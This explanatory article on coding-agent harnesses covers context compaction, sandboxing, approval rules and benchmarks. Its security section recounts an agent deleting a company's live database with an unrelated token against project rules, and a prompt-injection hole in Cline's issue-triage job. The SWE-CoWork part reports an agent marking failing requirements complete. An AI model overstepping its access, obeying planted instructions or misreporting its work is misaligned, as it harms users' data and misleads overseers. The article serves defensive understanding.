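Cline gives the model a tool called `condense` for requesting a summary. The model can call it between two parts of a task, whereas a summary triggered by an automatic threshold might come in the middle of one. Cline also has an automatic threshold in case the model never calls the tool. Of the 13 agents in Rombaut's study, only Cline gives the model a dedicated tool for this.

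### Why frequent trimming can cost more

Removing an old observation shortens every later prompt, but it also changes the text near the beginning, so the provider has to process everything after that point again at full price. The table compares three ways to handle the 100-step example, assuming that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and that the model takes the same actions in all three cases.

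| Method | Input tokens sent | Cost in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 7.63 million | 0.90 million |
| From step 51, drop the oldest remaining step before each call | 5.71 million | 3.95 million |
| Drop the oldest 25 remaining steps at step 51 and again at step 76 | 4.81 million | 0.68 million |

Dropping one step at a time reduces the number of tokens by a quarter but makes the run more than four times as expensive, because only the 2,000-token opening stays the same between calls and can be reused from the cache. Dropping 25 steps at once invalidates the cache only twice, and the run costs about 24% less than if the harness had kept everything.

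Yang and colleagues express this trade-off as a rule. Suppose the harness removes *B* tokens with *S* tokens after them, there are *R* calls left, and a cached token costs a fraction *c* of the full price. Removal saves money if:

*RcB* > (1 − *c*)*S*

The left side is the saving on later calls, and the right side is the extra cost of processing the following text again. If *B* = 1,000, *S* = 5,000 and *c* = 0.1, removal saves the normal price of 100 tokens per call but adds the price of 4,500 at the start, so it breaks even after 45 calls. If cached tokens cost half the normal price, it breaks even after five. A harness can measure *B* and *S*, but it has to estimate *R* because the length of the run isn't known in advance.

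In one experiment, mini-SWE-agent attempted 201 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with different methods of hiding old observations. One method hid all but the ten latest observations, which changed the prompt at nearly every step. With cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price, this cost 116% more than leaving the history alone for Qwen3.6-27B and 87% more for Qwen3-Coder. Without a cache discount, it cost 19% and 25% less, respectively. Another method hid observations in batches, whenever a rule predicted a saving. At the discounted price, it cost 2% to 3% more than leaving the history alone.

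Under the rule, deleting text should have produced a saving, but the models responded by reading files again and sometimes taking more steps. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026) found the same behaviour in 9,400 runs of mini-SWE-agent and Trae agent, another coding agent. In most settings that deleted some tool outputs and left the rest intact, the agents fetched deleted outputs again significantly more often than outputs they still had, by a factor of 1.5 to 5. When an agent with its full history went back to something it had already read, the median gap was six steps for mini-SWE-agent and twelve for Trae agent. A policy that protects only the last two steps therefore deletes a lot of text that the agent would have used.

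Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues evaluated 42 combinations of agent and deletion setting that left the last two steps intact. In 37 of them, the number of tasks resolved did not drop significantly. If all input tokens had the same price, 26 of the 42 would have been cheaper than keeping the full history, but with cached tokens at a tenth of the price, none were. Deleting random tokens within an observation sometimes led Trae agent to mistake the remaining fragments for damage to the repository and try to repair it.

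Compaction can still save money in long runs, where savings on more of the later calls can make up for the initial cost. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, GLM-4.7-Flash took 171 steps on average, and hiding observations in batches made its runs 12.7% cheaper. Summaries raised costs by 22% and 28% for two models. They lowered costs by 19% for a third, but that model also resolved 7.8 percentage points fewer tasks. Both studies used only open models running on the researchers' own computers, so leading commercial models may react differently.

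SWE-agent has a `polling` setting that makes its harness drop observations every few steps instead of at every step. This lets consecutive prompts share most of their text, but it also keeps some old observations for longer.

### OpenHands: a full log and a shorter view

OpenHands separates the record of a run from the text it sends to the model. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, in which the harness records everything that happens as an *event* at the end of a log and never edits or deletes events.

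Some events reach the model, including the system prompt, user messages, tool calls and observations. Others are only for the harness, such as a record that the user paused the run. According to the OpenHands documentation, errors can be either kind: the model gets the error from a failed tool call and can respond, but if the conversation itself fails, the harness stops the run and reports the error to the application.

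Before each model call, the harness builds a *view*, which is the list of events the model will receive. The *condenser* keeps this view from growing too long. OpenHands' *Condenser* explains the default process:

1. The condenser checks whether the view contains more than 120 events.
2. If it does, the condenser keeps the first four events and the most recent 55.
3. A language model, often a cheaper one, summarizes the events in between.
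4. The harness adds a condensation event to the log, containing the summary, its position in the view and the ID numbers of the events it replaces.
5. At the next step, the harness leaves those events out of the view and inserts the summary, which gives a view of 60 events.

A step with one tool call usually produces two events, the call and its observation, so the condenser would first act after about 60 steps and then about every 30. The 50-step example would finish before any condensation. But the threshold is in events rather than tokens, so a few very long observations could fill the context window before the threshold is reached. If the model provider reports that the prompt is too long, the agent can add a condensation request to the log, and the condenser acts on it at the next step.

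Suppose a summary of work on the date library leaves out the second copy of the leap-year rule. The search result that revealed it is no longer in the view, so the model has to search again. The log still contains the original result, so a developer can see what the summary omitted. In Aider, the summary overwrites the older messages in the harness's working history.

Wang and colleagues cite an earlier OpenHands result in which the condenser cut costs by up to half without making the agent perform worse. This is better than most of the results from Yang and colleagues. One likely reason is that OpenHands condenses a large block of history at a time, so it seldom invalidates the cache. The saving still depends on the provider's prices and the length of the run.

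### The redesign from V0 to V1

The first version of OpenHands, now called V0, put the agent, the user interfaces and the benchmark code in one large program. The agent and its sandbox ran as separate processes, so one could crash while the other continued, and their records of the conversation could differ. The settings had grown to more than 140 fields in 2,800 lines of code, and two runs with the same settings could behave differently.

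V1 divides the program into four packages. It keeps everything that changes during a run, including the event log, in a single conversation state, while the agent's own settings stay fixed. The harness saves each event as a small file, so after a crash it can reload the saved state, replay the events and continue from the last one. By default, V1 runs the agent and its tools together, and the sandbox is optional.

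The developers ran both versions for real users for 15 days and counted the errors caused by OpenHands rather than by model providers. V0 had 78.0 errors per 1,000 conversations and V1 had 30.0, about 61% fewer. Most of V0's errors came from communication between the agent and the separate process that ran its tools, including 43.0 per 1,000 from failed authentication and 18.8 from tool environments that were not ready. V1 had no errors of this kind, so most of the improvement seems to have come from running the agent and its tools together rather than from the event log.

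Compaction accounted for most of V1's remaining errors. A model provider had introduced new rules about how messages must fit together, and the condenser sometimes broke them. The developers have since fixed this bug. Removing events from the middle of a conversation can break such rules because a tool call and its result often have to stay together.

The log adds almost no delay. In a test with 39,870 events from 433 SWE-bench conversations, saving an event took a median of 0.2 milliseconds, and recovering the longest conversation, with 358 events, took 32.1 milliseconds. A model call, by comparison, usually takes between one and 30 seconds. The redesign made OpenHands more reliable, but with Claude Sonnet 4 it resolved 68.0% of SWE-bench Verified both before and after. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the resolve rate rose from 64.6% to 72.8%, which the developers attribute to V1's support for the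 model's extended reasoning.

### Does compaction help agents solve more tasks?

Compaction helps most when a run would otherwise end because the context window is full. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested this on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using the Yuj harness and the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model. The context window held only 20,480 tokens, which the example run would exceed on its fourteenth call. The control harness kept the full history and stopped when it no longer fit.

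The other version began shortening old tool results when the prompt reached half the window. It kept the newest four in full and only the beginning and end of older ones, with less text the older they were. In one Django task, it reduced a result of 26,684 characters to 512. The number of tasks resolved rose from 43 to 72. With larger windows, the difference mostly disappeared:

| Context window | Full history | Shortened results |
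|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 of 169 | 72 of 169 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 of 169 | 87 of 169 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 of 169 | 101 of 169 |

Shortening recovered about half of the tasks lost in going from the largest context window to the smallest. It also helped three other models resolve between 9 and 31 more tasks each in the small window.

The improvement may not come from shortening the history alone. The second version also detected when the model was repeating itself and prompted it to try something else, and it corrected some common mistakes in commands. Lewis did not test these changes separately and ran each task only once with each version. The extra solutions also required about twice as many model calls, because the second version's runs did not stop when the history reached the limit. Allowing runs to continue is largely the purpose of compaction.

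Fan and colleagues compared different types of compaction in a harness built for the purpose. They tested four models on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each model worked with four context window sizes and five strategies:

- keep everything and stop when the window is full
- replace old tool results with short notes
- do the same, but let the model recall the original results
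- summarize old messages
- replace old tool results first, with recall available, and summarize only if the history is still too long

Two further tests of planning and tools for each model and benchmark brought the total to 176 settings. On SWE-bench Verified, the four forms of compaction raised the resolve rate by an average of 35.7 percentage points with a 32,000-token window. The gain fell to 15.9 points at 64,000 tokens, 5.5 at 96,000 and 2.7 at 128,000. Over the same range, the share of runs without compaction that overflowed the window fell from 78.7% to 8.7%, while no run with compaction overflowed.

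The four forms of compaction had similar resolve rates, but the staged strategy had the lowest average cost. Its cost advantage is less certain under prompt caching, because Fan and colleagues' prices include no discount for cached tokens. The recall tool made little difference. In more than half of the settings where it was available, the model never used it.

### Plans and tools

A written plan can also help a model track its progress. In Fan and colleagues' harness, the model updates a plan through a tool, and the harness adds the latest version to each prompt without storing old versions in the history. They removed this plan in one test and all the predefined file and search tools in another. Both tests used the staged strategy and the 128,000-token window. The table shows the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified and the average cost per task.

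| Model | Plan and predefined tools | No plan | Plan, bash only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2%, $0.09 | 13.6%, $0.02 | 10.2%, $0.03 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0%, $0.34 | 46.6%, $0.25 | 42.4%, $0.35 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8%, $2.33 | 67.8%, $3.31 | 69.4%, $1.11 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6%, $3.14 | 69.0%, $4.65 | 45.4%, $1.72 |

The plan reduced the share of the smallest model's runs that ended before it had edited anything from 68.6% to 27.8%. For the largest Nemotron model and Mistral, the plan cut costs by about 30%, mainly because they spent fewer steps checking their work after an edit. Their resolve rates changed little.

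Mistral's results show that a model's size doesn't reliably predict whether bash is enough. Without the predefined tools, the model's resolve rate fell by 23 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified but rose by nearly 7 on Terminal-Bench, where it already used the shell for most of its actions. The predefined tools also checked Python files for errors after each edit, so their benefit did not come only from giving the model more ways to act. Fan and colleagues ran each setting once per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

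### Memory between sessions

Compaction preserves information only within a run, so some harnesses use memory files to carry information into later sessions. Cline's model can write rules to the `.clinerules` folder, and Gemini CLI's model can add notes to `GEMINI.md`. Each harness includes what its model wrote in later prompts. Codex CLI instead uses separate model calls to extract useful facts from recent sessions, combine them and remove old ones. SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent start every run without memory of earlier runs, which suits benchmarks because one task should not affect another.

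A note that the date library has two copies of the leap-year rule could save the next agent a search. But if a developer merges the copies, the note will be wrong until someone updates it. The harness also includes memory files in the opening text it sends at every step, so a 500-token file adds 50,000 input tokens to a 100-step run, although most of them will be cached.

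## Where do the agent's commands run, and what can they reach?

When the model in the leap-year run issued the command `python repro.py`, the harness ran it on a real computer. Unless something restricts it, such a command can do anything the user's account can do, which is much more than fixing a date library requires.

### What access does an agent need?

Besides files and a shell, many tasks require installed packages, network access or credentials.

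| Access | What the agent uses it for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Reading and editing code | The agent deletes work or reads private files |
| Shell | Running scripts, tests and git | One command can change anything the user's account can change |
| Installed packages | Running the project at all | Installing a package can run code written by a stranger |
| Network | Downloading packages, reading documentation | Private data leaves the machine, or harmful text enters the model's context |
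| Credentials | Opening pull requests, querying databases | The agent changes a live service in the user's name |

On a benchmark, network access can also let an agent download the published fix.

Blocking commands by name is weaker protection than a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what an agent's commands can reach, however the model writes them. A harness could block `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, but a Python script can delete files too, and so can the project's own tests, since running a test suite runs whatever code is in it.

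In September 2026, TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* relayed a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The claim rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, but there are better-documented cases.

### Aider: the user's machine and a git history

Aider runs on the user's own machine with no sandbox, and Rombaut found none in Gemini CLI or OpenCode either. mini-SWE-agent starts a new shell for each command, which he lists as a form of isolation, but this doesn't protect files.

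Aider relies on the user to supervise and on git to reverse mistakes. According to Aider's *Git integration*, the tool commits each of its changes to the project's history. If the user has uncommitted edits, Aider commits those first, which protects them and keeps them separate from its own. `/diff` shows changes since the last message, and `/undo` discards the last change.

If the model breaks `days_in_month` while fixing `is_leap`, the user can type `/undo` and ask again. But `/undo` relies on git, which only records files in the repository. If Aider runs a test that empties a real database, `/undo` can restore the code but not the data.

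### OpenHands: a container, now optional

SWE-agent, OpenHands, DARS-Agent, AutoCodeRover and Prometheus run commands in Docker containers. A command in a container cannot see the rest of the machine's files unless someone shares them with the container. If the container has its own copy of the project, a bad deletion destroys only that copy, but if the user has shared the real project folder, it destroys the real files.

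In the version of OpenHands that Rombaut studied, a small web server runs inside the container. The controller runs outside the container, sends each action to the server over HTTP, and gets back the observation. The other Docker agents run their commands in the container without a server in between.

V1 of OpenHands made the container optional, partly because of V0's connection errors. Wang and colleagues also point out that MCP is designed on the assumption that an agent can use the files, credentials and editors on the user's machine, so the developers had to write second versions of some tools to bypass the container. They add that when several users shared an application, one user's heavy web pages could exhaust a container's resources and crash other people's agents.

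A developer can now move an agent from the local machine to a container by changing a few lines of code. The agent's whole loop then runs inside the container with its tools, and the developer's program follows it over the network. Sandboxing is optional, and the default local run has none of its protection. Wang and colleagues say that optional sandboxing keeps this flexibility without sacrificing safety, which is true only for developers who turn the sandbox on.

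The OpenHands bash tool supplies a password or access token only to a command that refers to it by name, and replaces the secret with a fixed label if it appears in the output. This helps keep secrets out of the model's context. But the command still has the real value, so a faulty or malicious script could send it elsewhere.

### Codex CLI: limits set by the operating system

Codex CLI also works on the user's machine, but the operating system restricts its commands. By default, commands can write only to the project folder and temporary folders and have no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Codex enforces these limits with Apple's Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux, it uses Bubblewrap, which restricts the files a program can reach, and seccomp, which filters the requests a program makes to the operating system.

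Some folders inside the project remain read-only, including `.git`, which holds the project's history. An agent that deletes the source files therefore can't delete the committed versions, although it can still destroy uncommitted edits. The restriction also means Codex needs approval to commit. For folders without version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode.

An agent that can edit a project can normally read any password stored in it. OpenAI therefore lets users stop the agent from reading particular files while still letting it edit the rest of the project.

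Blocking the network is awkward when a project needs to download packages. In the cloud version of Codex, a setup phase can use the network to install them, and the agent then works offline by default. Codex removes any secrets needed for setup before the agent starts. Companies can also permit some destinations and not others. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's own policy, which allows expected sites, blocks a few, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

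### Cline: snapshots after each action

Cline's *Checkpoints* explains that the harness saves a snapshot of the project after every tool use, in a git repository separate from the project's own. The snapshots include files that the project's git does not track. The user can restore the files, the conversation or both.

Restoring only the files is useful when the model has understood the problem but made a bad edit, although the message list is then out of date. Snapshots can take up a lot of space and slow Cline down in very large repositories. Gemini CLI has a similar feature, which is off by default according to its *Checkpointing* documentation.

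Cline's documentation says that checkpoints make mistakes almost harmless, and it recommends them to users who let the agent act without asking. This is reasonable for edits to project files, but checkpoints, like tree search, cannot undo an action's effects elsewhere.

### When should the agent ask first?

Many harnesses ask the user for approval before some actions. If a harness asks about every command in a 100-command run, the user may start approving them without reading. If it asks about very few, a harmful command may run before anyone sees it.

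A sandbox reduces how often an agent has to ask the user for approval. Codex normally runs commands within the sandbox's limits without asking, and requests approval when a command needs the network or a file outside the project. Fixing the leap-year bug might need no approvals, because the model only has to edit and run local files.

Harnesses also let users set rules in advance. OpenAI's internal rules, for example, allow a command that only displays a pull request, and can block dangerous commands or require approval for them. OpenCode lets the user allow an action once, allow it always or reject it. Cline has separate settings for different tools and command patterns, and its most permissive mode never asks for approval.

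Other harnesses use a model to select which actions to bring to the user's attention. In OpenHands, each tool call can include a risk rating of low, medium, high or unknown, and the harness compares the rating with a threshold before running the command. In the built-in version, the agent's own model supplies the rating. If the model wrongly predicts what a command will do, it may well misjudge the risk too.

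Codex has an optional reviewer, a separate agent that assesses requests to go beyond the sandbox. It checks for risks such as data leaving the machine, searches for credentials and destructive actions. It can approve low-risk requests, but high-risk ones need sufficient authorization from the user. If the reviewer crashes or takes too long, the action does not run. Of the 13 agents in Rombaut's study, only Codex CLI used one model to judge the safety of another's actions.

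### A company loses its database

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes reservation management software for car rental businesses. The founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane).

The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion request. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The request took nine seconds and deleted the live database and the backups attached to it.

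PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers had to reconstruct bookings from payments and emails. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the company later recovered the missing data. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token's power, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the process for creating them didn't make the choice clear. Both agree that the token in this incident had far more power than it needed.

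Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules prohibited the model from taking destructive actions without being asked. These rules were only text in the model's context, and nothing in the harness enforced them here. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That fits the events, but a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted.

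The database was on Railway's servers, so neither Aider's commits nor Cline's snapshots would have saved it. A container would have helped only if the file with the token had stayed outside it. Codex's default sandbox would have blocked the request and asked for approval. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so a user who expected a cleanup in staging might have approved it.

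A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion, whatever command the agent sent. A delay would also have helped. Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before permanently deleting a volume, but the interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface.

### Prompt injection

Agents can also be tricked, although nobody tricked the one at PocketOS. In *prompt injection*, someone puts text in an issue, file or web page, and the model treats that text as an instruction. This can work because the model receives both the user's request and whatever the agent reads as text in the same context, and it may not distinguish between them.

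For example, someone could report the leap-year bug and add a sentence telling any coding agent to include a private settings file in its reply. If the agent can read that file and post publicly, it could leak the file. Limiting access to remove either ability prevents this leak, even if the model doesn't recognize the trick and obeys.

By default, Codex searches a stored index of web pages instead of fetching live ones, which reduces its exposure to text planted by attackers. OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted, because a stored page can contain such text too.

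The developers of Cline created a vulnerability of this kind in December 2025, when they set up an automated job to sort new issues on GitHub. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that the job gave Claude access to a shell. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, so a stranger could put instructions in the title and have Claude run commands.

The job could read the repository and write to issues, but it had no credentials for publishing software. However, it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that prepared Cline's releases. Someone who controlled the first job could use the cache to reach the second, which did have those credentials.

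Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February, and then removed the vulnerable jobs within half an hour. While replacing the credentials, the developers deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active for npm, a service that distributes JavaScript packages. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source agent.

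The unauthorized version was available for about eight hours. Cline found no malicious code in it, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that the code editor extensions were unaffected. But whoever held the token could have published malicious code.

The weak point was a cache that the two jobs shared, so a container alone would not have closed this gap. Separate caches would have blocked that route. The agent also had little need for a shell, since sorting issues mostly means reading text and adding labels. Approval prompts would have been impractical because the job ran automatically, with nobody there to answer them. An unattended agent needs limits that block unexpected actions without asking for approval.

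## How are these agents tested?

Most benchmarks for coding agents follow SWE-bench. They give the agent a problem that developers have already solved and check its patch with hidden tests. SWE-bench's successors use harder tasks, and some also grade the quality of the code.

### How a merged change becomes a task

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the developers had merged, meaning accepted into the project, and that both resolved an issue and changed at least one test file. A script then divided each pull request into the parts of a task:

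- **The repository** as it was just before the pull request.
- **The issue text**, including any comments from before the developer started committing code. Later comments might give away the solution.
- **The reference patch**, which is everything the developers changed outside the test files. The agent never receives it.
- **The hidden tests**, which are all the tests in the files that the developers edited or added for this fix.

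The script ran the hidden tests twice, first on the old code and then with the reference patch applied. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second are *fail-to-pass* tests, which check whether a patch fixes the problem. Tests that passed both times are *pass-to-pass* tests, which check that the patch has not broken anything. Jimenez and colleagues dropped tasks that had no fail-to-pass test or that would not install. They also dropped tasks whose tests called a function introduced by the fix, because an agent would be unlikely to guess its name.

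This left 2,294 tasks, about one in 40 of the original pull requests. In 60% of them, only one fail-to-pass test checks whether the agent has fixed the issue. The median task has 51 more tests to check that existing functions still work. Those tests come only from the files the developers edited, so a patch can break something tested elsewhere in the project and still count as correct.

### Scoring three patches

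Suppose the date library's developers corrected both copies of the leap-year rule and added tests for the years 2000 and 1900. The table shows how three possible patches would do on the hidden tests. Patch A corrects only `is_leap`, Patch B makes every fourth year a leap year in both files, and Patch C corrects both copies.

| Hidden test | Old code | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
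| Accepts 29 February 2000 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Reads "2000-02-29" as text | fail | **fail** | pass | pass |
| Accepts 29 February 2024 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Rejects 29 February 2023 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Rejects 29 February 1900 | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| Resolved? | | no | no | yes |

The first two are fail-to-pass tests and the other three are pass-to-pass. The test for 1900 is new, but it is pass-to-pass because the old code already passed it.

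Patches A and B each pass four of the five tests and get no credit. Patch C passes all five and counts as resolved, even if its code looks nothing like the developers' fix, because the tests only check what the code does. An agent that submitted patches like these for three different tasks would pass 13 of 15 tests (87%) but have a resolve rate of 33%.

The result also depends on which tests the developers wrote. Without the test that reads a date as text, Patch A would have counted as resolving the issue.

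### Lite and Verified

Running an agent on all 2,294 tasks is expensive, so Jimenez and colleagues also released SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from 11 of the 12 projects. These tasks are more self-contained than the rest and focus on bug fixes.

OpenAI and the SWE-bench team created SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, in 2024. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) explains that they did so because some of the original tasks had vague issues, overly specific tests or environments that were hard to set up. Human annotators screened out tasks with unclear issues or unfair tests, so a resolve rate on Verified is not comparable with one on Lite or the full set.

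In 2023, the best model in the original paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the full set with static prompting. On Verified, SWE-agent with GPT-4 resolved 22.4% in a submission from April 2024, and the coding tool Warp reached 71.0% in June 2025, according to leaderboard results collected in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026). Leading models have since come so close to the maximum on Verified that it no longer distinguishes between them, and some may have seen its older issues in training.

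### SWE-Bench Pro and its second version

SWE-Bench Pro was meant to replace Verified. Its 731 public tasks come from 11 actively maintained repositories in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and the solutions often span several files. Each task has a human-written specification that lists the requirements and the interface, such as the names of new functions.

These specifications still had gaps. One task asked for a scan of the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name could not be read, the agent was supposed to use the name of its folder, so agents returned `Sample.app`. The hidden test expected `Sample` because the developers' code removed the ending, a rule missing from the instructions. No agent solved the task until the instructions included the rule, after which all five systems that tried it succeeded.

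In October 2026, Dan, Da and colleagues released a revised set of 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. Their engineers could correct a task's instructions but never rewrote its hidden tests to match them. After each correction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference patch had to solve the task from the corrected instructions alone.

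The new version also changes grading. An agent has 50 minutes and can reach only its model over the network, so it cannot download the published fix. The harness saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the project and runs the hidden tests there. If time runs out, the harness grades the changes made so far. Of the 78 Gemini 3.8 Flash runs that reached the time limit, 65 passed.

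Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, resolved all but four of the tasks (99.4%). GPT-6 Astra in Codex resolved 96.9%, and the weakest of the 11 systems, Haiku 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent, resolved 87.2%. Dan and colleagues therefore created a Hard split of 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash resolved 94.9% of the full set but only 58.8% of the Hard split, while Opus 5 resolved 98.0% of the Hard split. Each task in the Hard split accounts for two percentage points, so even this split cannot rank the best systems.

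### Terminal-Bench and Aider's exercises

Terminal-Bench tests a wider range of work on the command line, and its tasks need not start from a GitHub issue. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 in which the agent has to build a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, the Python library that Aider uses for its repository map. The code must decide whether two networks have the same structure. It has to pass two checks:

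1. Its answers must match those of NetworkX on many kinds of network, including empty ones.
2. It must run at least 5,000 times as fast as NetworkX, averaged over a set of hidden test cases.

The prompt describes the goal and both checks in detail, so the difficulty is almost entirely technical. There is no bug to find and no reference patch to imitate.

Aider's polyglot benchmark consists of short programming exercises, and the model starts with the file it has to change. The benchmark tests whether the model can write correct code in a valid edit format, but not whether it can find the code that needs changing, so it is a poor guide to how well an agent would do in a large repository.

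### FrontierCode: would a maintainer merge it?

A project may reject a patch that passes every test, for example because it duplicates existing code or changes unrelated files. Cognition designed FrontierCode to measure whether a project would accept an agent's patch. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). The first version, from June 2026, had 150 tasks from 36 repositories. The prompts are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. They include the project's guidelines on testing and style, but the agent has to infer much of what the maintainer wants.

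Each task has a list of grading criteria. Some are *blocking*, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed even one of them. Such a patch scores zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted total of the criteria.

For the leap-year bug, a simplified, invented list might include the blocking criterion that the library accepts 29 February 2000 in every form. It might also give three points for a useful new test and one for moving the rule into a shared function. Patch A would fail the blocking criterion and get zero, however good its tests were. A patch that corrected both copies of the rule and added the test, but left the duplication, would get three points out of four, or 75%.

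A model's result is the average of these scores, so a result of 45% does not mean that maintainers would accept 45% of its patches. Because no patch can score more than 100%, the share that clears every blocking criterion is at least as high as the average, and probably higher.

Version 2.0 came out on 27 October 2026. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. Cognition put more emphasis on thoroughness, such as fixing every instance of a bug when the prompt mentions only one. The second copy of the leap-year rule is this kind of problem. The new version separates models much more clearly:

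| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with 49.1% on 9 November, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% in the same comparison, which Anthropic published. The conditions were unequal, because Fable used its second-highest effort setting, which lets a model reason at length, while Carbon used a medium one.

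Raising a model's effort setting does not always improve its score. At its maximum setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one setting down. At a lower setting, it cost $6.72 per task and scored about the same as Opus 5.5 did for $12.82, even though Fable costs twice as much per token.

Cognition sells its own coding agent, so it is useful that others also run the benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* combines 132 FrontierCode tasks with 66 from Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 124 questions about existing code. Each part has equal weight, and each agent attempts every task three times.

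### Longer and messier work

Other benchmarks from autumn 2026 move further away from the single, well-described issue. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from the private code of real companies. In one, the agent has to fix invoices that leave out tax. Some businesses set their own tax rate, some rely on an outside tax service, and some customers are exempt.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), an agent receives 20 requests in succession for the same project, so later work builds on whatever it did earlier. *Take It From Here* (2026) has agents take over a project that is already under way, using its history to work out what remains to be done. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra, which took all three tests:

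| Benchmark | Amount of work | Completed by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Specific Labs' Real-SWE | 10 tasks, eight runs each | 33.8% |
| *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* | 280 chains of 20 requests | 51.1% |
| *Take It From Here* | 37 takeover tasks | 10.8% |

The samples in the first and last rows are small. The 10.8% is four tasks out of 37, and was the best result of six agents. Fable 5.1 led on Real-SWE with 38.8%, but with only ten tasks, its lead over GPT-6 Astra could easily be due to chance.

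The 51.1% success rate on chains of requests includes 42 chains in which the agent missed a request or broke something and later repaired it. If every step must be right the first time, the rate is 36.1%. An agent that got each request right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete 20 in a row about 36% of the time, so an agent that usually succeeds on single tasks can still often fail on a long series of them.

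*sudo L7* (2026) also grades the judgement expected of a senior engineer. An attempt with working code can fail if the agent did not point out a risk or overstated what it achieved. The strongest agents pass about half of their attempts.

### SWE-CoWork: most of the tests, few of the assignments

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, November 2026) tests agents in a simulated software company. The benchmark has 101 assignments in 101 real repositories. For each assignment, the agent gets a short briefing and must find out the requirements from 26 simulated colleagues and the company's records, some of which conflict. It then makes the change, and hidden tests check the result.

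According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the reference solutions for the assignments add nearly 3,000 lines across 60 files on average, compared with about 33 changed lines in SWE-bench. An agent has eight hours and typically needs information from six colleagues.

The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Opus completed seven assignments and GPT-6 Astra completed eight. The next best of the 11 models passed 39% of the tests and completed one assignment.

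Both figures can be true because an assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass. If an agent passes all 20 tests on one assignment and 12 of 20 on each of nine others, it has passed 128 of 200 tests, or 64%, but completed only one of the ten assignments, or 10%.

Xuan also gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. The share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but neither model completed any more assignments. In the imaginary example, this would be like passing 15 tests instead of 12 on each of the nine unfinished assignments, which would raise the total share of tests passed to 78% but still leave only one assignment complete.

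Missing information explains some of the failed tests, but not all of them. Opus obtained just 64% of the requirements that its colleagues held, often because it didn't return to a question after a colleague had asked it to wait. Of the requirements it marked as complete, 31% failed their tests. A false report of completion may be worse than an openly unfinished task for a developer who relies on the agent's report to decide what to check.

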